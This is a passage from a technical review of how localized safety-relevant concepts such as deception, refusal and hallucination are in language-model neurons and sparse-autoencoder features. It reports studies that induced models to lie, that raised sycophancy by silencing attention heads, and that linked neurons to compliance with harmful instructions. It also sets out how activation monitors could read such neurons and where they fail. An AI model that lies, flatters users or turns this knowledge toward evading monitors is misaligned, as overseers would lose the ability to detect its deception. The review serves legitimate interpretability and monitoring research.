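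The right baseline also depends on the quantity being measured. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the participation ratio to the overall strength of each neuron's outgoing weights in small networks. One layer of 256 neurons had a participation ratio of about 154, or 0.60 of the number of neurons. Each strength combines many weights, so random weights would give nearly equal strengths and a ratio close to 256. The measured ratio therefore indicates concentration, even though 0.60 is close to the 0.64 expected for bell-curve coordinates. The strengths were concentrated mainly because the network hardly used about 84 of the neurons.

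### Privileged axes

An axis is privileged if the network's computation treats it differently from other axes in the same space. A neuron's axis is privileged because the network applies a nonlinear step to each neuron separately. If that step sets negative values to zero, two neurons with activations (1, −1) become (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same starting point can be written as (0, 1.41), which has no negative coordinate, so setting negatives to zero would leave it unchanged. The result therefore depends on which axes the step is applied to, and the network applies it to the neuron axes.

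The residual stream has no such step. We could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would produce exactly the same text. The stream is rescaled to a standard size before each layer reads it, but the weights can absorb any effect of the rotation on that step. The rotation would, however, change every index computed on the stream's coordinates.

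The choice of axes matters even for comparisons within one model. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) computes Hoyer and Gini on the coordinates of a model's last hidden state, comparing inputs at the same layer and token position. That controls for many differences, but rotating the axes could still reverse a ranking. For example, (1, 0) is sparser than (0.71, 0.71) on the original axes, but a 45-degree rotation can reverse that order. The results therefore describe activity on the original axes, which training may have made unusual.

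A privileged axis need not correspond to one concept. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that a network trained to classify can represent the underlying concepts in any linear mixture if it has enough neurons. Each neuron represents exactly one concept under further conditions, including nonnegative activations, low activity, and exactly as many neurons as concepts.

A simplified case shows why the ban on negative values matters. Take two independent concepts, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and a neuron that combines them with weights whose squares sum to 1. The neuron's variance is then always 1, and its average squared activity is 1 plus the square of its mean:

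| Weights on the two concepts | Mean activity | Average squared activity | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 | 3 | no |
| 0.71, −0.71 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The mixture in the last row uses the least energy, but it requires negative activations. If activations can't be negative, the neuron that represents one concept uses the least. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, all the networks recovered the concepts up to a linear mixture, but individual neurons matched individual concepts only when the concepts were sparse and the activations were non-negative. Llama 3.1 8B allows negative activations and probably represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the proof doesn't imply that each of its neurons represents one concept.

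### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the choice of axes matters in a real language model. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is").

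They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb to the wrong one, and used two scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference that remains when every unit under study is held at its average activation. "Circuit alone" means that only the units outside the circuit are held at their averages. Suppose the full model has a preference of 4 and the baseline is 0. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the preference, and it is 0.9 if the circuit alone gives 3.6. Completeness tests whether the model needs the circuit, and it is 0.1 if the other units give 0.4 without it. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

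Arora and colleagues used four types of sentence, including ones with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each type, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same feed-forward layers' outputs. The outputs are weighted sums of the activations, so they contain no additional information, but each output unit is a coordinate of the residual stream and mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons.

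Neurons still looked somewhat less sparse than SAE features until the researchers changed how they ranked them. Their first method estimated each unit's effect by averaging gradients over ten steps between two inputs. Their second, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that match the network on the given input, and needs only one pass. The approximations affect only the ranking, and the final tests used the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the neuron circuits as sparse as the SAE circuits. The size of a circuit therefore depends on the search method as well as the units being counted.

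The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units, so there could be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. The SAE circuits could include the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This part counted as one unit although it isn't a single feature, which makes the SAE circuits look smaller than they are. The advantage of activations over outputs also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

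A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In one study, researchers started from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and needed about a tenth of up to 500,000 candidate connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. They also note that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Adjusting the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

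None of this shows that deception or harm is equally sparse. Subject-verb agreement depends mainly on whether one noun is singular or plural, and it shows up in a single word of the model's output. A harmful reply can run to hundreds of words and draw on many abilities. Chen and colleagues needed about 20,000 neurons to transfer safe behaviour. The stream's arbitrary axes can't explain that number, because theyculled it from neurons, as Arora and colleagues did. But they chose the neurons whose activations had changed most, and ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output, which was Arora and colleagues' method, might reduce the number.

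### From a direction to the neurons that write it

Researchers can also start with a direction in the residual stream and work out which neurons write to it, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) does for refusal. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the component of its output pattern along the refusal direction. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a component of 0.2 contributes 0.6.

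One can then apply an index such as the participation ratio to these contributions. If three neurons contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 2.2. Rotating the stream doesn't change this ratio, because the neurons' patterns and the refusal direction rotate together. This ratio is therefore a better measure of how many neurons carry a direction than the direction's spread over the stream's own axes.

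Measuring only what neurons write directly misses any effect a neuron has on refusal by activating a later neuron. Feed-forward neurons also can't compare different tokens, so *From Detection to Refusal* argues that they transform and stabilize a safety signal already in the residual stream, and can't detect which word in a request is harmful. Counting only these neurons would leave out the attention heads that gather the information.

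### High-variance axes

Another way to choose non-arbitrary axes is to derive them from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state of the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Acharya and colleagues ranked the axes by how much the matrix's rows vary along them, then measured how much of each concept direction lay along each axis. They tested 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms, in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

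The score is 0 if a concept's share on each axis matches that axis's share of the variance, and negative if the concept lies more on the low-variance axes. The average was −0.28, and all 17 models scored below zero. But random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28, because they don't favor the high-variance axes. For example, if two axes have 90 and 10 percent of the variance, a random direction has on average half its squared length on each. The first axis then covers 90 percent of the variance but only 50 percent of the direction, which gives a score of −0.2.

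Concepts lay further towards the low-variance axes than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions included both Llama 3.2 models and Mistral 7B. The average difference across all 17 models was 0.08, so the effect is much smaller when measured against chance.

A negative score also doesn't mean that a concept is distributed. In the example with two axes, a direction that lies entirely on the second axis scores −0.45, the lowest possible value. The score measures where a concept lies, and measuring how many axes it uses requires a participation ratio on the same axes. A researcher who simplifies the data by keeping only the high-variance axes may discard the concept.

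The result also depends on where the concept direction comes from. In four models, Acharya and colleagues computed concept directions from the differences between the unembedding rows for pairs of words, without running the model on any text. These directions scored about +0.07, against −0.10 for random pairs, so they lay more along the high-variance axes than the random pairs did. The researchers leave open whether abstract concepts such as honesty follow either pattern.

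### Selectivity in larger models

The number of selective neurons may rise with model size even as their share of the total falls. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the second if neither correlated more closely with any other neuron in the opposite model.

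In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights, the number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore had three to five times as many matches, and the share of neurons that matched was only a third to a half as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the other neurons' average selectivity stayed near zero. Selectivity here was the kurtosis of how closely a neuron's output pattern resembled each token in the vocabulary. It measures whether a neuron promotes a few tokens, not whether it responds to a few inputs.

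Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron in Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. An average over all neurons would hide the first neuron's accuracy.

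The study's explanation is that models dedicate neurons to the concepts that help most with prediction, and represent the rest in superposition. Larger models have room for more dedicated neurons, but they also represent more concepts. The study tested no safety concepts, so it is unknown whether deception or trust helps prediction enough to get dedicated neurons. The trend may also differ between concepts. A study listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, probed for over 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Representations became sparser with scale on average, but not all features followed the same pattern.

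### Dictionaries have no natural size

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of rotation, since rotating the stream would rotate the dictionary entries with it. Their new problem is that the researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had about 130 times as many entries as Tiwari and colleagues', so ten features can mean very different things in different studies.

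A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for threats, while a larger one has separate features for blackmail and threats of violence. Each threatening message still activates one feature. But if the two kinds are equally common, the average difference between threats and other messages is spread equally over two features, so its participation ratio rises from 1 to 2 even though the model hasn't changed. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

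Arora and colleagues compared neurons in Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Neurons remained competitive with both, but the test doesn't establish which dictionary size is right. Zhou and Klindt give conditions under which a dictionary can recover the true concepts. Few concepts must be active at once, and different small sets of active concepts must always produce different activation patterns. For a real model, researchers don't know how many true concepts there are or whether these conditions hold.

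Measured sparseness can also rise just because there are more units. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) varies the number of units in a different kind of autoencoder from 2 to 2,048. Lifetime sparseness, measured with the rescaled Treves-Rolls index, increased with the number of units, so scores from dictionaries of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

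Researchers train sparse autoencoders to use few features, so a low count of active features isn't by itself evidence of a sparse code. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) therefore fitted dictionaries to both the token representations of small language models and random Gaussian data. They estimated the number of active features by dividing the sum of the feature strengths by the largest, with a penalty for reconstruction error. The estimate was much lower for the language models than for the random data, which supports a sparse description. On artificial data, however, the estimate was accurate only up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so it can't reliably distinguish 30 from 100.

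Feature labels may also be unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features automatically labelled as related to deception failed both activation and steering tests, while the combined activity of unlabelled features still helped detect whether a model was complying with rules. Counting only the features labelled "deception" would have missed that signal.

### Direct measurements of safety concepts

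Literature searches found no study that computes a Treves-Rolls, Gini, Hoyer or participation-ratio value for deception or harm, and none for trust, which the searches covered less thoroughly. Existing studies usually report the number or share of components that pass a cutoff.

*SEAL* (2026) comes close to a direct measurement. It takes the absolute difference between each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and counts the neuron as safety-critical if that difference is more than two standard deviations above the mean across neurons. If the signed differences were only normally distributed noise, about 4.5 percent of neurons would pass. The paper puts safety-critical neurons at about 3 percent of the total, a figure from earlier work. Under this rule, a share of that size isn't evidence of concentration, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a few very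 large differences would raise the standard deviation and let fewer neurons pass. A participation ratio on the same differences, compared with the ratio for shuffled prompts, would be more informative.

Researchers choose other counts themselves. *Tripwire* selects a fixed 2,500 safety neurons in each of three models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) lists the top 20 in Qwen3 4B and shows that the ranking depends on the type of harm. Most of the 20 also ranked highly for prompts about suicide, but the most important neuron for safety in general wasn't among the top 500 for suicide. Such lists can show which neurons matter most and where they are, but their length doesn't measure sparseness.

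The closest work on deception by neuroscientists is Yang and Buzsáki's *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024). They induced 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights to lie knowingly, and found that the models' representations passed through three stages. By replacing activations, they traced lying to a "surprisingly sparse set of layers and attention heads" in the third stage. Steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to that stage's layers. The abstract gives no index of the set's sparseness.

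*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found that intervening on 46 attention heads, less than 1 percent of those in Llama 2 70B, was enough to affect instructed lying. The newer *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that silencing a small set of heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while factual accuracy stayed at about 70 percent.

Attention heads are less arbitrary units than the axes of the residual stream, because each head computes its own pattern of attention between tokens. But a head is much larger than a neuron. Each head in Llama 2 70B produces 128 numbers per token, so 46 heads produce 5,888. Lying might depend on one direction within each head or on many, and we can't tell which by counting heads.

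## How samples, baselines and correlated neurons distort the measurements

The measured sparseness of a concept depends on the inputs, the units' background activity and the method of selecting units, as well as on which units are counted. Some errors from these sources make a concept look more localized than it is, and others make it look less localized.

### Small and narrow sets of inputs

With *N* inputs, a neuron's lifetime Treves-Rolls index *a* can't fall below 1/*N*. A neuron that responds to one of 20 test prompts scores at least 0.05, even if it would respond to only one text in a million. A neuron that responds to none of them has no score, and if researchers leave such neurons out of the average, they lose the ones that respond most rarely. Both effects make a code look denser than it is. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the average on random halves of the inputs.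 If the average is clearly lower on the full set, the set is still too small.

Narrow input sets can make a neuron look more selective than it is. If every deceptive example contains a word that the honest examples lack, a neuron that responds to that word looks perfectly selective for deception.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem in features that seemed to track reasoning. Written reasoning is full of words such as "Wait" and "But", which could activate a feature by themselves. They took the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly into the web text.

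Between 45 and 90 of the 100 features became more active, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 features showed a large effect, meaning a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Another language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not react. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that left it nearly inactive. None of the features passed this test. The test is strict, since a feature can fail on texts written as counterexamples and still work on ordinary ones, but it does show that the label "reasoning" overstated what these features detect.

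The penalty that makes an autoencoder sparse may favour such cues. Suppose reasoning adds 3 along one direction because of a recurring word, and 0.3 along each of 100 directions perpendicular to it and to each other because of the content of the argument. The two parts are equally long, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. A typical penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. The word's coefficient falls to 2.5, while all 100 coefficients for the content become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized autoencoder.

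The same two tests would work for safety concepts. Researchers can insert the suspected cue words into honest texts and paraphrase the deceptive ones. Al Zami and colleagues similarly compared lies with identically worded honest answers, and one apparent deception signal disappeared in two of the models.

### Silent units and misleading averages

An average can hide two very different kinds of unit. Collins and Jin had suggested this for the medial temporal lobe, and Magyar and Collins tested the idea in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), using later recordings from 1,194 units in the human hippocampus. Each session used an average of 97 pictures.

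They compared a model with one kind of unit to a model with two. In the best fit with one kind, every unit responds to 0.26 percent of pictures. In the best fit with two, 6 percent of the units respond to 2.6 percent of pictures, and the other 94 percent respond to only 0.1 percent. These values imply the following numbers of units:

| Pictures a unit responded to | Observed units | Expected with one kind | Expected with two kinds |
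|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

The model with one kind of unit predicts twice as many units with a single response as the recordings contain, and hardly any with three or more responses. In the model with two kinds, about nine in ten of the units that respond to several pictures come from the 6 percent minority, so a study that describes only its most responsive units describes an unusual group. The model with two kinds also fits the entorhinal cortex well, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

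Even the nearly silent cells may each respond to more than one concept. After allowing for recorded units that mix signals from two cells, Magyar and Collins estimate that these cells respond to about 0.06 percent of pictures. If a person knows a million concepts and each picture activates only one, each cell would respond to about 600 concepts. The number would be smaller if each picture activated many related concepts.

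The Treves-Rolls index, *a*, can miss this kind of sparseness. Suppose a cell produces 20 spikes for one picture in 1,000, 3 spikes for 333 others and none for the remaining 666. Its *a* is 0.31. Without the one strong response it would be 0.33, so the index mostly reflects the weak responses. With a threshold of 10 spikes, the share of pictures that the cell responds to is 0.001.

Magyar and Collins use this argument to explain how cells that respond strongly to very few things could produce the average of 0.34 that Rolls reports for the macaque hippocampus. They also point to human recordings in which the most common values of *a* were below 0.1, with a second peak near 1, so that an average would describe few of the cells.

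They conclude that a threshold is the better measure for cells with rare, strong responses, but concede that it makes less sense for cells that usually fire fast. Rolls would object that weak responses also reach the next cell and can carry information. Reporting the distribution of *a* together with the share of responses above a threshold would let readers judge both claims.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found neurons in Meta's OPT models that never activated on a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. Neurons in these models output exactly zero when inactive. In the largest model studied, which has 66 billion weights, these "dead" neurons made up more than 70 percent of some layers. They were all in the first half of the network.

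Dead neurons, like unused dictionary features, lower *a* without changing the participation ratio. Researchers should therefore report the share of dead neurons and compute *a* with and without them.

A neuron may also look dead because the sample lacks the rare inputs that activate it. The same OPT model has 5,351 neurons that activate almost only on a few specific tokens, usually variants of one word. If tokens were independent, seeing no activations on 20 million of them would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only activation rates above about one in 7 million.

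### Units that stay active whatever the input

A population can also look sparse because a few units are strongly active for every input. To measure this pseudosparseness, Lehky and colleagues average the correlations between a population's responses to different stimuli. The index is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if the same pattern of activity appears every time. They constructed two artificial populations that both had a kurtosis of 1.705, but one had a pseudosparseness of 0 and the other 1.

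In 15 sets of recordings from macaques, covering areas from the first visual area, V1, to the frontal cortex, the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Much of the shared pattern seems to come from the cells themselves. In one monkey, 66 V1 cells had almost the same average activity for striped patterns as for natural images, with a correlation of 0.987 across the cells.

Differences in baseline activity can produce this result, as in the invented example below.

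| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Text B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Baseline | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The responses to the two texts have a correlation of 0.93, mostly because neuron 1 is always very active and neuron 4 never is. After subtracting the baselines, only neuron 2 responds to text A and only neuron 3 to text B, and the correlation is −0.33. In a simulation by Lehky and colleagues, giving all cells the same baseline lowered the index from 0.737 to 0.328, and using a wider range of stimuli lowered it further. Some of the highest values in the recordings come from experiments with only eight stimuli, so the small sets may partly explain them.

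A population with a high index can still carry information. In the table, neurons 2 and 3 identify the text perfectly despite the correlation of 0.93. But when the index is high, a sparseness score is a poor measure of how many neurons distinguish one input from another.

Researchers can compute the index before and after subtracting a baseline, but they have to calculate the baseline from inputs outside the test set. When there are many test inputs, subtracting each neuron's average over those same inputs pushes the correlation close to zero whatever the neurons do.

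Constant activity can also make the results of an ablation experiment misleading. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had the small model Qwen3 0.6B choose which of two cities was a country's capital. He selected 12 neurons whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the right city. Setting them to zero reduced that preference by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it.

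Replacing the activations of the 12 neurons with the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model depends on these neurons being active, which could be mistaken for evidence that they help identify capitals, but nothing suggests that they carry information about Paris or any other city.

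A better check is therefore to replace a neuron's activation with zero and, separately, with its value from a comparable input. Li and colleagues set their truth neurons to zero, so some of those neurons could simply have a constant activation that the model needs for answering in general.

Always-active neurons can also turn up in searches for groups of related neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the five most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. They linked two of the remaining neurons only if the pair appeared together much more often than the neurons' individual frequencies would predict.

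### Hallucination neurons and the choice between duplicates

Correlated neurons cause a different problem, because a sparse probe may select one and leave out the others. In the best-documented case, which concerns hallucination, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 is enough to predict whether a model's answer is false.

They had each of six models answer general-knowledge questions ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of what it adds to the residual stream by the length of its whole layer's output, and averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict from these ratios whether the answer was false. The training minimized

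prediction error + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients).

The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive coefficients hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. The share they published works out to about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe on these neurons classified new trivia answers with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a probe on the same number of random neurons. Its accuracy fell to 43 percent on questions about invented things, but probes on the other five models scored between 72 and 97 percent on those questions.

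The neurons affected more than factual errors. Amplifying them generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, give in to users who doubted a correct answer and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore link the neurons to a broad tendency to comply.

The L1 penalty makes it hard to interpret which neurons the probe selects. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total coefficient of 2. The table compares the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the coefficients.

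| Coefficient of neuron 1 | Coefficient of neuron 2 | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so it favours neither neuron. The L2 penalty is lowest when the two have equal coefficients. Real neurons are rarely exact duplicates, so small differences determine which one the L1 probe keeps. If neuron 2's activations happen to be 1 percent larger in one sample, the probe can get the same output from neuron 2 alone with a coefficient of 1.98 instead of 2, so it drops neuron 1. In the next sample, it may drop neuron 2 instead.

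The same argument applies to larger groups. If 100 nearly identical neurons carry a signal, an L1 probe may select just one, while an L2 probe uses all 100 about equally. The L1 result would look like a localist code, but the difference between the probes comes from the penalty, not the model.

### Five checks on a selected set of neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with slightly different training data in Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked. Of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, nine gave an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions, eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions and four gave 0.63 on general questions from the web.

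Gao and colleagues had found about 35 neurons in the same model, an estimate based on the share of neurons they published. The two studies used different training data and penalty strengths, so the number of neurons found depends partly on the researchers' choices.

Cavus and colleagues ran five checks to test whether only the selected neurons could do the job. In the table, overlap is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined.

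| Question | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Do selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set? | more than about 30% do | 19 of 22 do |
| Does resampling the training data give the same neurons? | average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does an L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest? | fewer than half are the same | 0 to 25% are the same |
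| Does suppressing them have more effect than suppressing random neurons from the same layers? | no clear difference | accuracy of 47.2%, against 48.2% with random neurons suppressed and 49.6% with none |
| Do other datasets give the same neurons? | overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

We would expect the first three results if the L1 penalty picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. But the choice isn't arbitrary across the whole model. An overlap of about 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means they share six or seven, while two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one.

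The finding that 19 of 22 neurons have close substitutes also needs care. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they can be far from duplicates. Each neuron's strongest correlation was between 0.61 and 0.97. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7. If nearly all do, hallucination neurons are not unusual in this respect. They also didn't suppress the partners to test whether doing so has the same effect on the model's answers.

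Comparing datasets gives better evidence that neurons can substitute for one another. The neurons selected on web questions did not overlap with those selected on biomedical questions. A probe trained on the web questions still reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones, so entirely different neurons can carry much of the same signal.

The causal evidence is weak. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia by 2.4 percentage points, but suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The published significance test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unaltered, not with suppressing random neurons.

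The direction of the effect is also surprising, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should not make correct answers rarer. It could fit Gao and colleagues' broader account, in which the neurons make a model more willing to answer at all. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether suppression also damages general abilities. They call their thresholds rules of thumb, and both their models belong to the same family.

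A second re-test points to the same instability. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained sparse probes for five models in six areas, including law, finance and computer code. When they trained the same probe with different random seeds, the resulting sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.47. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the area they were trained on but only 0.56 in the others.

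Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subject areas, but they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the task was to judge the tone of financial news or spot a security flaw in code. Such mistakes need not involve inventing facts. In Cavus and colleagues' study, all the probes transferred between three sets of factual questions, although some did so only modestly. Together, the studies suggest that different kinds of factual question partly share a signal, but they don't suggest that one signal indicates every kind of error.

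### When any one neuron can be spared

Substitutes also affect ablation, but in the opposite direction. Removing them one at a time can miss a group that matters, as with neurons B and C in the mail filter.

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically. The median KL divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities has moved and is 0 when nothing changes, was 4.99. Removing six random neurons had little effect.

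The six neurons were also nearly enough to produce the behaviour within their layers. When the researchers kept only these six and four always-active neurons, and removed the other 86,000 or so in the same six layers, the median divergence was just 0.053. The behaviour is therefore very sparse, but an index based on the damage from removing each neuron individually would miss the group. Removing suspected substitutes together avoids this problem.

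Even a group that passes this test may contain several smaller groups, each sufficient on its own. Yavuz studied questions with an intermediate step, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question that asks only for the intermediate answer (here, France). In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

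Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so he tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference on its own. Calling them "the 12 neurons responsible" would therefore have been misleading.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for confidence after seeing some of the results. Some of the effect came from general disruption, because activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer. He identified the separate subsets from the model's relative preference between two answers, without checking what the model would write.

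### Choosing and testing units on the same data

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that seem to detect a concept only by chance. Suppose none of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons carried any information about deception, and they all varied independently. On 100 honest and 100 deceptive texts, the best neuron would still have an AUROC of nearly 0.7, and the sum of the ten best would have an AUROC above 0.9. On new texts, both would fall to about 0.5.

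Researchers usually guard against lucky selections by choosing neurons on one set of texts and testing them on another. Gao and colleagues did this for detection, so luck in the search can't explain their probes' accuracy on new questions. Their test of side effects is less independent. They chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the probe's score for detecting false answers and the model's score on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. If the model still does well on trivia after suppression, that is partly because they selected for it. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they adjusted the cutoff for truth neurons according to the damage it caused.

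Yavuz measured this error by selecting 12 neurons on one set of questions about capitals, then testing the same neurons on ten new questions. The effect of setting them to zero fell only from 27 to 24 percent, so little of it came from selection. The neurons also lacked question-specific content, a separate problem that testing on new questions of the same kind could not reveal.

Comparisons with random neurons can also make a selected set look special when it isn't. Gao and colleagues matched their random neurons only in number. In a layer where 70 percent of the neurons are dead, a random set of ten contains only three live ones on average, and suppressing the dead ones has no effect. Suppressing almost any set of active neurons would have a larger effect. Random neurons should therefore match the selected ones in layer, as in Chen and colleagues' control, and in how often and how strongly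 they are active.

Random neurons, even well-matched ones, are a poor comparison for a set chosen as the best of thousands, because no search selected them. A fairer comparison is to shuffle the labels "honest" and "deceptive" and repeat the whole procedure, including the selection. This shows how many neurons the search selects from noise, and how well they score on the data used to select them.

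To account for correlated neurons, Cavus and colleagues propose a further comparison, not yet run, in which the control neurons are drawn from those that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If suppressing these controls changes the model's answers just as much, the selected neurons are only part of a larger group, and researchers should report the size of that group.

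## What each answer implies for monitoring a model

A monitor checks a running model and raises an alarm when a concept such as deception appears. It needs components whose activity indicates the concept, whether or not the model depends on them. Neuron A in the mail filter was active on every scam, so a monitor could rely on it even though removing it changed nothing. In a real model, Gemma 3 4B, the hallucination neurons helped detect false answers even though suppressing them did little more damage than suppressing random neurons.

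Some of the best evidence for localization is about weights, which a monitor can't use to tell one input from another. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned have the same values on every input, so a monitor would have to read the activations they influence. There may be far more of these activations than pruned weights.

### Reading a few neurons

If a few neurons carry a concept, a monitor can read just those neurons, and a person can check what each one responds to. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for such neurons by training probes that could use at most *k* neurons. With *k* set to 1, they found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a context, such as Python code.

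A neuron's precision and recall can indicate what it responds to. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to several things or to something broader than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text. A neuron that responds only to false denials of knowledge could therefore have perfect precision as a deception monitor and still miss every invented fact.

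The choice of negative examples also affects which neurons a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may find a neuron for people in general. Similarly, a deception probe trained against unrelated honest texts could find a neuron for sales talk rather than deception.

The main weakness of monitoring a single neuron is that if the neuron is noisy, the monitor has no other reading to correct the error.

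### Why a weak signal in many neurons can be easy to read

A signal too weak to use in any one neuron can be strong in the sum of many. The standard measure is *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), the difference between a neuron's average activations in two cases, divided by the standard deviation within each case. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width,

AUROC = Φ(*d*′ ÷ √2),

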